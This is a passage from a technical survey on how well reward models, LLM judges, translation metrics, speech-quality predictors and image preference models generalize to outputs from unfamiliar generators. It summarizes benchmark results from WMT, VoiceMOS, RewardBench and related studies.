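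Style seems to account for much of the Skywork reward model's scoring. The benchmark *RM-Bench* (2024) pairs right and wrong answers written in plainer and more elaborate styles. Zhu and colleagues report that the Skywork model scored 88.4% on the "easy" pairs, in which the right answer has the more elaborate style, and 47.5% on the "hard" pairs, in which the wrong answer does. Random guessing would score 50%.

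LLM judges shared the bias to very different degrees. Zhu and colleagues asked six of them to compare Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO with the much stronger DeepSeek-V3 on 1,000 prompts. The published mismatches imply that, based on human ratings, DeepSeek-V3 should win about 71% of the time. A fine-tuned judge from the Skywork series chose it only 34% of the time. The reasoning models Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1 came much closer, at 76% and 78%, although DeepSeek-R1 was judging a model from its own developer.

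### Confidence on unfamiliar responses

An unfamiliar style can also make a reward model's confidence misleading. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested a small reward model on pairs of summaries. They translated the source texts, the summaries or both from English into French, Spanish and German. They measured accuracy and calibration error, which is the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right.

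| Source texts | Summaries | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

The summary reward model's accuracy fell 6.6 points when the responses changed and only 2.0 points when the prompts changed. By contrast, Singh and colleagues' fine-tuned judges lost more accuracy on new questions, perhaps because they had memorized answers to the old ones. The summary reward model seems to have relied little on the source text. When LeVine and colleagues replaced words in the prompts at random, its accuracy fell less than they expected, even when the prompts were completely random. A judge that can choose between two summaries without a readable source must be relying heavily on how the summaries are written.

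When small random changes were made to the words of the *responses*, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the reward model became overconfident. With large changes, confidence fell as well, and calibration became better than on normal summaries. If this pattern extends to new generators, the riskiest would be those whose responses look almost familiar, because the scores would show no sign of a problem. LeVine and colleagues also tried to detect unfamiliar responses from the size of the scores. Their detector rated a translated pair as more unusual than a normal one about 73% of the time, where chance is 50%.

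This is indirect evidence about unseen generators, because translating text or scrambling its words is not the same as using output from a new system. Both changes can also damage the differences in quality that the judge has to detect.

### Does the type of reward model matter?

The usual kind of reward model, called *discriminative*, gives a response a single number. A *generative* reward model is a language model that reads two responses and predicts which is better, "A" or "B". In *GRAM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same 400,000 preference pairs. They also trained their own variant, GRAM, which first learns to write pairs of responses to a prompt, without preference labels, and then learns to compare them. The table gives pair-level accuracy.

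| Reward model | Test pairs from the training dataset | RewardBench | HHH-Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative | 69.3% | 74.1% | 76.0% |
| Generative | 66.8% | 80.0% | 80.3% |
| GRAM | 70.4% | 85.1% | 85.4% |

The discriminative model was better on familiar data and worse on the two outside benchmarks. The same was true of the 3-billion-parameter versions. Wang and colleagues suggest that a single score is easy to overfit, while reading two responses and an instruction makes the training task more varied and encourages more general learning. Generative reward models may also generalize better because they keep using the language model's existing ability to compare texts, whereas discriminative ones must learn their scoring layer from scratch.

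GRAM also uses label smoothing, which treats each preference label as slightly uncertain. If d is the difference between the model's internal scores for the chosen and the losing response, the loss for one pair becomes

−log σ(d) + εd

The first term is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, which always falls as d grows. The second penalizes large gaps. With ε = 0.1, the value Wang and colleagues used, the loss is lowest at d = ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, and widening the gap further raises it. This is relevant to another of Verhoeven and colleagues' findings, that reward models use much of their capacity on pairs with an obvious winner, where they can reduce the loss by widening the gap. But smoothing alone raised the generative model's RewardBench score by only 0.7 points, and most of GRAM's gain came from adding the unlabelled stage.

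RewardBench changes both the prompts and the responses, so these results can't isolate the effect of new generators. Generative models also don't always have the advantage. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested 24 reward models on sets of four responses in different styles, written by a pool of seven leading language models. Each set comes with prompts that ask for each of the four styles, so the right choice changes with the prompt. A reward model that ranked the responses the same way for every prompt would score exactly 50% on pairs, because each response is the right choice equally often.

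The best discriminative model scored 70.0%, and the best small generative one 66.8%. When Zhou and Li reworded the prompts, the discriminative model ranked all four responses in the same order 58% of the time, and the generative one 35%. These models differ in training data as well as type, so the comparison is less controlled than Wang and colleagues'. It does show that even the best reward models often rank responses by their learned preferences when a user has asked for something else.

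Some reward models never compute a separate score. DPO can train a language model directly on preferences, and the result doubles as an *implicit* reward model, with the reward

r(x, y) = β ln[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the trained model gives to response y after prompt x, π_ref(y | x) is the probability the same model gave it before training, and β is a constant. A response earns a high reward if training made it more likely. An *explicit* reward model instead computes its score with a small added layer.

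In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained implicit and explicit reward models from six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, using the same data and loss. They then had GPT-4.1 reword the test responses or translate them into French or Spanish. This is unusually close to a controlled test of how reward models handle a new generator's style, because the questions stay the same and the content of the responses should too.

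| Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs from the training dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| The same pairs, reworded or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

Explicit reward models remained more accurate on the reworded responses, although they lost 8.7 points. Rewording may have removed real differences in writing quality, so wording alone may not explain the whole loss.

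In a simpler experiment, Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer answers that agree with a statement over answers that disagree. Both types were perfect on the original answers. On paraphrases of those answers, the explicit models stayed perfect, but the implicit ones preferred the agreeing answer only about 2% of the time.

The cause lies in how one training example affects other responses. In an explicit model, if training changes only the final layer, the reward of a new response changes in proportion to

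⟨h_new, h_chosen − h_rejected⟩

where each h is the model's internal representation of a response. Paraphrases have similar representations, so their rewards rise together. An implicit reward is a matter of probabilities, which must sum to one. Making "Yes" more likely can make "Sure" less likely, and so lower the reward of an answer that means the same thing. Zhou and Li's results agree with this on a larger scale. Of two reward models built from the same 8-billion-parameter model, the explicit one scored 62.7% and the implicit one 55.4%, not far above a fixed taste.

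However, implicit models did better on mathematics and code, and Razin and colleagues don't fully explain why. When they trained on mathematics instead, both types scored close to 50% in other domains.

### Reward models and policies from different families

A reward model can score well on a benchmark and still work poorly for training a particular language model. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) evaluated more than 100 reward models on 1,865 prompts, with most of the responses drawn from 20 language models. The scores predicted results well in best-of-N sampling but less well in RLHF training.

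Malik and colleagues found that in RLHF, the reward model should be built from a model of the same lineage as the policy, because otherwise the trained policy can be significantly worse. They conclude that choosing the reward model with the highest benchmark score doesn't ensure a good result. A lower-scoring reward model from the policy's lineage may work better.

This fits the idea that reward models assess familiar kinds of text more reliably, but doesn't establish it. The lineage finding concerns the model a reward model is built from, not the models that generated its preference data. RLHF also changes the policy's outputs during training, so a mismatched reward model may simply be easier to exploit.

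Malik and colleagues also report that reward models score about 20 points lower on the new benchmark than on the original RewardBench. Verhoeven and colleagues cite this drop as evidence that familiar data had inflated earlier results. But much of the drop could come from the format, because reward models have to pick the best of four responses on the new benchmark and the better of two on the original. If a reward model were right in 90% of comparisons, and the comparisons were independent, it would rank the right answer above all three wrong ones only 73% of the time (0.9³).

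### When habits are a fair guide

A reward model's preference for certain generators is often justified. On PRISM, the reward models ranked the 21 generators much as users did, with a Kendall's τ between 0.81 and 0.85. Zhu and colleagues also found a strong positive correlation between reward scores and Arena ratings for all five of their reward models, despite the outliers.

Some stylistic preferences also match what people want. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) altered responses to add one stylistic feature at a time, then compared the preferences of four reward models with those of people. The two differed least on structured formatting, by about 15%. The reward models favoured jargon and vague statements much more than people did.

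A habit can be a useful clue to quality as long as the two go together in the models being judged, but they may not go together in an unseen generator. A small model can learn a large model's headings and lists without learning its accuracy, and Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO may be an example.

Training on outputs from more models might make a reward model less likely to use style as a shortcut for quality, since no single model's style would predict the winner in many pairs. But if strong models share a style, adding more of them makes that style a better predictor of winning.

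So far, the evidence that training on many generators dilutes the influence of any one is not encouraging. Generator identity mattered a great deal on PRISM even with 21 generators. The Skywork collection combines several preference datasets, yet the reward model trained on it had the largest mismatch of the five that Zhu and colleagues tested. They also trained that model further on 55,000 human comparisons from Chatbot Arena, which cover many generators. Its mismatch fell only from 0.639 to 0.459, and its average accuracy on RM-Bench dropped from 69.9% to 60.4%. However, this was a brief update to a finished reward model, and training on broad data from the start might work better. A proper test, which none of these studies ran, would vary the number of generators in training while keeping the amount of data fixed, then measure accuracy on a generator left out of every training set.

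### Remedies and what they were tested on

Only one of the remedies in these studies has faced generators that its designers deliberately held out.

| Remedy | What was new in the test |
|---|---|
| Calibration to human ratings (Zhu and colleagues) | Two generators left out of the calibration |
| Explicit instead of implicit rewards (Razin and colleagues) | The wording of the responses, and separately the domain |
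| Generative training with an unlabelled stage (Wang and colleagues) | Prompts and responses together |
| Reweighting the training pairs (*Patterning in Practice*) | RM-Bench's prompts and styles |

Zhu and colleagues' method compares an overrated generator with a reference model and adds a constant to all the overrated model's scores so that its win rate agrees with the Arena ratings. It then uses the corrected scores to relabel 20,000 pairs of responses and trains the reward model on the new labels. For the Skywork model, this cut the mismatch on the calibrated pair from 0.639 to 0.03 and raised its RM-Bench average from 69.9% to 71.5%. The corrected model's win rates also moved closer to human win rates for two generators not used in the calibration, Qwen2-72B-Instruct and Mistral Large.

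The correction depends on which model wrote an answer, not on how good that answer is, so it can replace one shortcut with another. Before calibration, emojis appeared 2.4 times as often in winning responses as in losing ones. In the relabelled data they appeared only 0.6 times as often, so a reward model could now learn to penalize any generator that uses them. The method also needs human ratings of the overrated generator, and a newly released model has none. Until people have rated it, a developer has to assume that a correction learned from older models carries over, and so far the evidence for that comes from two generators, both released in 2024.

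## Do translation metrics hold up on new kinds of translation system?

Learned translation metrics still worked well when language models began to replace older translation systems. In 2024, metrics trained mainly on ratings of pre-2020 systems assessed the new translations much better than word-matching formulas did. They did worse in 2025, but new languages, harder texts and entries tuned on the metrics are likelier causes than the change in the kind of system. Narrow quality gaps between the best systems are a separate problem, which also affects untrained formulas and human raters.

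### A yearly test on unseen systems

WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, holds an annual competition in which developers use their systems to translate a new set of texts and people rate the results. Metric developers score the same translations without seeing the ratings. A metric trained on earlier years' ratings is therefore tested on new systems every year.

The texts and sometimes the languages also change, so WMT doesn't isolate the effect of a new generator, whereas Singh and colleagues' experiment did. But WMT also tests formulas such as BLEU, which counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a human reference translation. BLEU has no training data that could become outdated, so changes in its performance give a rough idea of how much the test itself has changed.

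COMET-22, the 2022 version of COMET, uses a pretrained language model to turn the source, translation and reference into lists of numbers, from which it computes a score. BLEURT-20 reads the translation and reference together and ignores the source. According to *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?* (Freitag, Mathur and colleagues, 2024), COMET-22's training ratings come mainly from the 2017–2019 editions of WMT, and BLEURT-20's from 2015–2019. Both sets are "direct assessments", in which mostly non-expert raters score each translation from 0 to 100.

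Google's MetricX series adds expert ratings to the training data. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) describes training the 2025 version in two stages, first on direct assessments from 2015–2023 and then on an equal mixture of these and expert ratings from 2020–2023. Both stages include artificial examples of failures that are rare in the real data, such as a fluent translation unrelated to the source.

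The expert ratings follow Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). Annotators mark each error in a translation and grade its severity. A major error adds 5 points to the passage's score and a minor one adds 1, except that minor punctuation errors add 0.1. A passage too garbled to annotate scores 25. A passage with one major error, two minor ones and a misplaced comma would score 7.1. A system's score is the average over all its rated passages, and lower is better.

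### Old metrics and language-model translators

WMT24 was the first edition with a major focus on translations by language models, including GPT-4, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Freitag and colleagues tested 26 metrics on English–German, English–Spanish and Japanese–Chinese, using MQM ratings as ground truth. Each metric's final score averages six results, two per language pair.

The first result for each language pair measures system-level agreement. For every two systems, a significance test produces one p-value from the human ratings and another from the metric's scores. A value near 0 strongly favours the first system, a value near 1 strongly favours the second, and 0.5 favours neither. The metric earns

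1 − |p_human − p_metric|

and the average over all pairs of systems is its *soft pairwise accuracy*. If the human p-value is 0.02, a metric with 0.05 earns 0.97 and an undecided metric with 0.50 earns 0.52. A metric that is confident in the wrong order, with 0.98, earns 0.04.

The second result is pair-level accuracy on translations of the same passage. When the human ratings for a pair are tied, the metric counts as correct only if its scores are also tied.

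| Metric | Ratings it learned from | Average | Lead over source-only baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMetrics-MT (best entry) | 2020–2022, used to combine other metrics | 0.725 | 0.212 |
| MetricX-24 | 2015–2022 | 0.721 | 0.208 |
| COMET-22 | Mainly 2017–2019 | 0.688 | 0.175 |
| BLEURT-20 | 2015–2019 | 0.686 | 0.173 |
| BLEU | None | 0.589 | 0.076 |
| Source-only baseline | 2017–2022 | 0.513 | – |

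The source-only baseline doesn't use the translations, so only scores above roughly 0.513, its own score, indicate that a metric can judge translation quality. COMET-22 and BLEURT-20 achieved more than 80% of the best entry's lead over this baseline, and BLEU achieved 36%. Ratings of systems at least five years old were still a good basis for judging translations by language models.

Age probably doesn't explain all of the gap between these two metrics and the best ones. Juraska and colleagues trained one version of their metric only on direct assessments and another only on expert ratings. Both kinds of data ran up to the same year, but on English–German the version trained on direct assessments had a pair-level accuracy of 50.4%, compared with 54.7% for the one trained on expert ratings. COMET-22, which also relies on direct assessments, trailed MetricX-24 on that task by a similar margin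 of five points.

Another part of WMT24 covered more than 100 linguistic phenomena, using 137,000 test items from 100 translation systems. Freitag and colleagues report that metrics detected linguistic errors more accurately in translations by language models than in those by systems with the older neural architecture.

A diagnostic metric that uses only the translation, without the source or a reference, averaged 0.650, well above BLEU. This result is less reassuring because such a metric can't check whether the meaning is right. Some of the success of learned metrics may therefore come from recognizing good writing, much as LeVine and colleagues' reward model could choose between summaries without a readable source. But in 2025 a diagnostic metric of the same design scored 0.533, far below BLEU's 0.657.

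The choice of systems also limits what WMT24 can show, because people rated only the submissions with the best automatic scores. If metrics had badly underrated a new kind of system, it might never have reached the human raters, and the error would have stayed hidden. The filter may also have made the test harder, because good systems are more difficult to rank than a mixture of good and bad ones.

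WMT25 again used automatic metrics to choose which translations people would rate. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that automatic scores may favour systems that use metrics to choose among their own candidate translations. *WMT26 General MT shared task* (Kocmi, 2026) announced that people would rate every system. WMT (2026) planned to sample weaker systems less and less often as the evaluation went on, which saves money without excluding them at the start.

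### The reversal in 2025

In 2025, language models prompted as judges overtook learned metrics at ranking translation systems. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports soft pairwise accuracies of 0.849 for GPT-4.1 and 0.833 for Claude 4, compared with 0.711 for MetricX-25 and 0.709 for COMET-22. BLEU also scored higher than both of these learned metrics, at 0.770.

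The next table shows results from three editions for COMET-22, chrF (an untrained formula that compares sequences of characters), and each year's leading prompted judge. The WMT24 figures are averages calculated from the published results. The WMT26 figures are official results reprinted in *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026), a report on Tencent's translation models.

| System-level agreement | WMT24 (3 language pairs) | WMT25 (14) | WMT26 (8) |
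|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| COMET-22 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Leading prompted judge | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.92 |

COMET-22 fell by 0.11 between 2024 and 2025, while chrF rose by 0.09. Language models were already prominent in 2024, so their arrival can't explain these changes. MetricX-25 fell similarly, from 0.88 on nine WMT24 language pairs, which its developers used for validation, to 0.71 at WMT25.

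Lavie and colleagues point out that much else had changed: the organizers had deliberately chosen difficult texts, the passages were longer and fewer, and the languages and translation quality varied more. Some entries had also used metrics in their training. Without those entries, COMET-22 rises to 0.77 while chrF stays at 0.79, which nearly closes the gap between them.

chrF's success also depended on the quality of the reference translations. Its agreement with human ratings was 0.15 lower in language pairs with poor references than in those with excellent ones, while COMET-22's was only 0.04 lower. chrF's high average therefore doesn't make it the safer choice for every language pair.

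COMET-22's score partly recovered in 2026, although its training data were a year older by then. It also beat xCOMET-XXL, a larger metric trained on more recent expert ratings, which scored 0.82. If the main problem were the age of the translation systems in the training data, xCOMET-XXL should have scored higher, although the two metrics also differ in other ways.

### Why LLM judges did badly on single passages

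The LLM judges that led the system ranking in 2025 did poorly on individual passages. Their pair-level accuracy was 0.489 for GPT-4.1 and 0.352 for Claude 4, compared with 0.539 for COMET-22 and 0.554 for chrF. Lavie and colleagues call for further analysis of these surprising results, but their figures suggest that tied scores partly explain them.

The source-only baseline gives all translations of a passage the same score, so it is right only when the human ratings are tied. It scored 0.193, so about 19% of pairs were ties. A judge that ordered translations at random and never called a tie would score about 0.40, because it would get half of the other 81% right. Claude 4 scored lower, yet it was one of the best at ranking systems. The most plausible explanation is that it often gave equal scores to translations that people had rated differently.

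Judges were penalized less for equal scores in 2024, when 43% to 68% of pairs were ties by the same calculation. Most of the 2025 ratings came from a different method, Error Span Annotation (ESA), in which raters mark errors and then choose an overall score from 0 to 100. Freitag and colleagues had already noticed that GEMBA-ESA, a prompted judge that often produces ties, ranked lower when they compared it with ESA ratings.

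WMT26 replaced pair-level accuracy with a correlation between differences in a judge's scores and differences in human scores. On this measure, a prompted Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 0.736, compared with 0.610 for COMET-22 and 0.601 for chrF, so the best LLM judges now led on single passages as well as whole systems. Better models may have contributed as much to this change as the new measure did.

In the Tencent team's results, a judge that uses Llama 3.3 70B averaged 0.697 over the two levels, below COMET-22 at 0.736 and chrF at 0.746. This contradicts the team's conclusion that all the LLM-based judges clearly outperform conventional metrics. Model size alone doesn't determine how well a judge performs. Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues report in *CompactQE* that open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters can outperform fine-tuned metrics at ranking systems if a single prompt asks for scores,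 error annotations and corrections.

### New languages, domains and errors

WMT24 allows a partial comparison between the effects of new systems and new languages. Many of the same language models translated in all three language pairs, but only English–German had appeared in earlier metric training data. Freitag and colleagues suggest that this may have disadvantaged fine-tuned metrics on the other two pairs.

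| System-level agreement at WMT24 | XCOMET (fine-tuned) | GEMBA-ESA (prompted) |
|---|---|---|
| English–German | 0.905 | 0.793 |
| English–Spanish | 0.791 | 0.838 |
| Japanese–Chinese | 0.890 | 0.908 |

XCOMET led by 0.11 on the familiar language pair and trailed by 0.05 and 0.02 on the new ones. With three language pairs this could be a coincidence, but the pattern is consistent with unfamiliar languages hurting its performance more than unfamiliar translation systems do.

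Freitag and colleagues summarize evidence on new domains (subject areas or types of text) from a biomedical test set that Vilém Zouhar and colleagues built. The set has MQM ratings in 11 translation directions. Compared with untrained metrics, learned metrics did worse on this set than on WMT's usual texts, apparently because they had overfitted to those texts. Many of the translations date from 2021 or earlier, so new translation systems are unlikely to explain the difference.

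A change of domain doesn't always harm learned metrics. WMT's main task covered news in the years that supplied BLEURT-20's ratings, and WMT24 added literature, speech and social media. Learned metrics still beat word-matching formulas in all four domains. Biomedical text may be harder for them because translation quality there depends on specialist terms, though the summary contains no test of that explanation.

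A new type of system can also cause problems by making a new type of mistake. At WMT25, some systems translated into the wrong language, dialect or script, such as Serbian in Latin letters instead of the required Cyrillic, or Modern Standard Arabic instead of the required Egyptian Arabic. The automatic filter didn't flag any major problem, so these translations reached the human raters, who often scored them below 10 out of 100.

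Lavie and colleagues then used the F1 score to test how well each judge identified such catastrophic translations. F1 is high only if a judge finds most of the bad translations and raises few false alarms. On English–Serbian, a second human rater scored 86%, Claude 4 73%, MetricX-25 49% and COMET-22 42%. On English–Bhojpuri, the scores were 78%, 61%, 37% and 30%, in the same order. These scores overstate how well the automatic judges perform, because Lavie and colleagues chose each judge's cut-off to maximize its score on the same ratings.

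The metrics do seem to generalize poorly to these errors, but the difficulty comes from the type of error rather than the type of system. A translation into the wrong dialect can be fluent and keep the meaning of the source, so a metric trained on mistranslations and clumsy wording has learned little about penalizing it. Most of these languages also had few earlier ratings. A language model that translates into the correct form of German does not present this difficulty, because it does not make this type of error.

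Prompted judges also carry assumptions from old data. In *Pterodactyl*, Garland and Berger (2026) built a judge for WMT26 by choosing prompts and models that worked well on English–German data from 2023 and English–Chinese data from 2025. One of its tasks was to identify translations without errors, which requires a cut-off score. Because the 2026 raters would use a new method, Garland and Berger preferred a prompt whose accuracy changed little when the cut-off moved, even if another prompt had higher peak accuracy. They acknowledge that applying the result to new languages was a leap of faith.

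### When the best systems are almost equal

Metrics have little to measure when translation systems make few errors. In the English–Spanish part of WMT24, GPT-4 had an MQM score of 0.12, or one minor error in about eight passages. Pair-level accuracy on that language pair ranged only from 0.680 for the source-only baseline to 0.689 for the best metric, so one of the six results in the WMT24 average hardly distinguished good metrics from useless ones.

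It is also easy to trust a metric too much when the gap between systems' scores is narrow. For each metric, Lavie and colleagues calculated how large a score difference must be to give 80% confidence that the metric's scores differ significantly, and how large it must be to give 80% confidence that human ratings also differ significantly.

| Judge at WMT25 | Its own scores differ significantly | Human ratings differ significantly | Ratio |
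|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.87 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| COMET-22 | 0.0041 | 0.017 | 4.1 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.64 | 2.9 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.5 | 6.1 | 4.1 |

If one system beats another by 0.01 on COMET-22, the difference will usually be statistically significant, but people may well find no reliable difference between the two systems. The mismatch is similar for GPT-4.1 and for BLEU, which isn't trained on any system's outputs, so unfamiliar systems aren't needed to explain it.

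*Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026) examined the same difficulty at the level of single passages. Three professional linguists annotated two Russian translations of each of 300 English passages from WMT24 and WMT25. The study used two of the linguists as ground truth and compared the third with each of them. The third linguist ranked the two translations correctly 75.3% of the time. The figure was 58.3% for the learned metric xCOMET-XXL and 58.7% for GPT-5.4 with a widely used judging prompt. The best automated setup, which combined the annotations of several language models, reached 69.3%.

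Prompted and fine-tuned judges were about equally far from the expert until Popov and colleagues improved the prompts and combined several models. The set covers a single language pair and was deliberately challenging, so the absolute numbers would probably be higher on ordinary translations.

WMT's own human ratings had an even lower ranking accuracy, at 42.7%. The WMT raters had marked only 12.3% of the errors that the linguists marked, compared with 46.8% for the third linguist. Translations with no marked errors would have tied. Some apparent failures of metrics on strong systems may therefore be cases where the metric detected a difference that the official raters missed. Averaging over many passages removes much of this noise from rankings of whole systems, but it can't recover errors that raters consistently overlook.

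## Do judges of speech, images and summaries cope with new generators?

Judges of speech and images usually rank new systems in roughly the right order when the systems differ clearly in quality. Their scores can be far off even then, and they do much worse at comparing good modern generators with one another. In summarization, many metrics got even the ranking wrong once GPT-3 arrived, placing the system that people liked best near the bottom.

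### Predicting how listeners rate synthetic speech

A mean opinion score (MOS) is the average rating that listeners give a speech clip, usually on a scale from 1 to 5. A MOS predictor is a learned metric that estimates this average from the audio alone. A common design starts with a speech model, such as wav2vec 2.0, pretrained on unlabelled recordings. It averages the model's internal representation over the clip and adds one layer that converts the result into a score.

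Listeners' ratings depend on what else is in the test. *Unseen but not Unknown* (Pieper and Voran, 2026) gives the example of a clip that averages 3.0 in one listening test and 3.8 in another. A predictor can therefore predict the wrong scores for a new test while ordering the clips correctly, so researchers report two measures. Squared error measures the distance between predicted and actual scores. Spearman's rank correlation compares their order, with 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. If an otherwise perfect predictor adds a constant c to every score, its squared error is c² but its rank correlation is still 1.

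In *Generalization Ability of MOS Prediction Networks*, Cooper, Huang and colleagues (2021) trained predictors on BVCC, a collection of 7,106 clips from 187 speech systems. They applied these predictors to three other listening tests, first unchanged and then after fine-tuning on a third of each test's clips. The table gives clip-level results for a small wav2vec 2.0 model.

| Listening test | Squared error, before and after | Rank correlation, before and after | Squared error on unseen systems, after |
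|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese, 2019 | 3.67 → 0.36 | 0.56 → 0.84 | 0.87 |
| English, 2019 | 1.50 → 1.07 | 0.49 → 0.56 | 1.23 |
| Japanese, 2018 | 1.20 → 0.35 | 0.42 → 0.67 | 0.33 |

On the Chinese test, a squared error of 3.67 means a typical error of 1.9 points on a scale that spans only four. With about 450 rated clips, the typical error fell to 0.6 points, but it was still 0.9 for the two systems absent from those clips. This comparison comes closer to isolating the generator's effect, because the language and the listening test were the same. Errors on unseen systems were significantly larger on the Chinese and English tests, but usually not on the Japanese one, where the "unseen" system combined components already present in the predictor's training data. Each test had only one or two unseen systems, so these figures are rough.

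*SOMOS*, a dataset of newer synthetic voices, provides a clearer case of scores shifting while the ranking mostly holds. *SOMOS* (2022) reports that a predictor trained on BVCC had a system-level mean squared error of 1.597 (a root-mean-square error of about 1.26 points) but a rank correlation of 0.805. Training on SOMOS reduced the squared error to 0.016 and raised the correlation to 0.893. The retrained model's results imply that the systems' true scores had a standard deviation of at most about 0.24 points. Misordering such similar systems could hardly cause errors of 1.26 points, so most of the original error was probably a shift shared by all the systems' predicted scores.

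### The VoiceMOS challenges

The VoiceMOS Challenge, a competition for MOS predictors, keeps some speech systems out of the training data. *The VoiceMOS Challenge 2022* (Huang, Cooper and colleagues, 2022) compared each team's errors on seen and unseen systems. On the main test, drawn from BVCC, none of the 21 teams did significantly worse on unseen systems, although one of the organizers' baselines did. The best system-level rank correlation on this test was 0.939. On a separate test of Chinese speech, four of the 15 teams and two baselines did significantly worse on unseen systems.

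The 2023 edition was harder because most of its tests came without any ratings to learn from. Cooper, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *The VoiceMOS Challenge 2023*, report these system-level rank correlations:

| Test | Best team | Average team |
|---|---|---|
| French speech, main task | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| French speech, second speaker | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Converted singing | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Noisy and enhanced speech | 0.95 | 0.63 |

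The averages are a better guide for someone choosing a predictor, because nobody knows in advance which will do best. Three teams did much better on the second French test than on the first, while two teams and both baselines did much worse. For noisy and enhanced speech, the teams did have ratings from an earlier, similar test, but several still overrated two unseen methods for cleaning up speech, especially when the background noise was other people talking. A correlation of 0.95 across 97 conditions doesn't rule out errors of this kind.

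Pieper and Voran propose a more systematic test, in which they train a predictor on nine datasets and then retrain it with one left out. The drop in correlation on that dataset is its "concealment gap". The gaps were generally smallest for the model based on wav2vec 2.0. On a large set of phone calls, this model reached a correlation of 0.81 without training on the set, compared with 0.83 when trained on that set alone. One of its largest gaps was on a set of neural codecs, which compress and rebuild speech with neural networks. New methods of producing sound seem to lower the correlation more than new datasets with familiar conditions do.

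### When all the voices sound good

More recent challenges have focused on harder distinctions, such as those between top-quality systems. One track of *The VoiceMOS Challenge 2024* (2024) used new listening tests of roughly the best 50%, 25%, 12% and 6% of the BVCC systems. *Iterate to Differentiate* (2026) reports that most existing predictors struggled to rank these systems. Unfamiliar generators are unlikely to be the main reason, because predictors are commonly trained on BVCC data.

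The 2025 edition moved to music and general audio and attracted 24 teams, according to *The AudioMOS Challenge 2025* (2025). The organizers then returned to speech because participants told them its main problems remained unsolved. In *The VoiceMOS Challenge 2026*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe an emotional-speech track with 10 systems in training and 14 in the test, and an accented-speech track with 21 in training and 25 in the test. They don't report separate results for seen and unseen systems. On a third track, on enhanced speech, the best clip-level rank correlation was 0.779 for rating single clips but only 0.487 for predicting how strongly listeners would prefer one clip to another. Predictors chose the right clip more often when listeners heard a larger difference.

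*The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards* (Asonitis, Zuluaga Gomez and colleagues, 2026) tested existing predictors on pairs of clips from older and newer systems. The table gives pair-level accuracy for UTMOS, a widely used predictor. The last column shows how often an individual listener agreed with the majority on pairs that had a clear one.

| Clips | UTMOS | Individual listener |
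|---|---|---|
| BVCC (older systems) | 89.2% | 88.7% |
| SOMOS | 66.7% | 83.6% |
| TTS-Arena (modern systems) | 57.7% | – |
| TTS-HP (four commercial systems) | 51.0% | 76.4% |

On the commercial voices, UTMOS did no better than chance, and slightly worse than always choosing the longer clip (52.4%). But the listeners had little shared preference for it to predict. When Asonitis and colleagues split each pair's 15 listeners into two random groups, the groups' majorities agreed only 53% of the time. Each of the four systems won between 49% and 51% of the votes. The first row also makes the predictor look better than it is, because *UTMOS* (2022) describes a system built for the first VoiceMOS Challenge, whose main data was BVCC.

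The SOMOS result is better evidence of poor generalization. Individual listeners agreed with the majority only 5 points less often than on BVCC, while UTMOS's agreement fell by 22 points. Averaging over many clips still helps on SOMOS, where UTMOSv2, a successor to UTMOS, had a rank correlation of 0.46 for clips and 0.84 for systems. On the defect-free modern voices, no predictor's system-level correlation exceeded 0.50.

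Predictors also miss some kinds of errors, which could mislead evaluators when a new system makes different mistakes. They reliably detect inserted glitches, but *Beyond Naturalness* (2026) found that none of the tested MOS predictors significantly detected mispronounced sounds, wrong word stress or badly placed phrase breaks, all of which human listeners notice. A voice with clean audio and odd stress would therefore probably score too high.

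### Preference models for images

Image preference models are reward models that score an image for a given prompt. The early ones learned mostly from the images of one family of generators. According to *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), ImageReward learned from about 137,000 expert comparisons, and PickScore from about 500,000 choices by visitors to a public website. Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) note in *HPSv3* that the images being compared came mainly from Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, and its variants. The training data for HPSv2, the second Human Preference Score, covered more types of generator but nothing later than Stable Diffusion 2.0.

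Ma and colleagues collected a new dataset, HPDv3, that adds photographs and images from later generators such as FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3, and used it to train HPSv3. In the table below, the first two numerical columns give pair-level accuracy on the old and new test sets, and the last gives the rank correlation with people's ranking of generators.

| Preference model | HPDv2 (older) | HPDv3 (newer) | Ranking of generators |
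|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 74.0% | 58.6% | 0.77 |
| PickScore | 79.8% | 65.6% | 0.81 |
| HPSv2 | 83.3% | 65.3% | 0.87 |
| CLIP, retrained on the newer data | 82.3% | 63.5% | – |
| HPSv3 | 85.4% | 76.9% | 0.94 |

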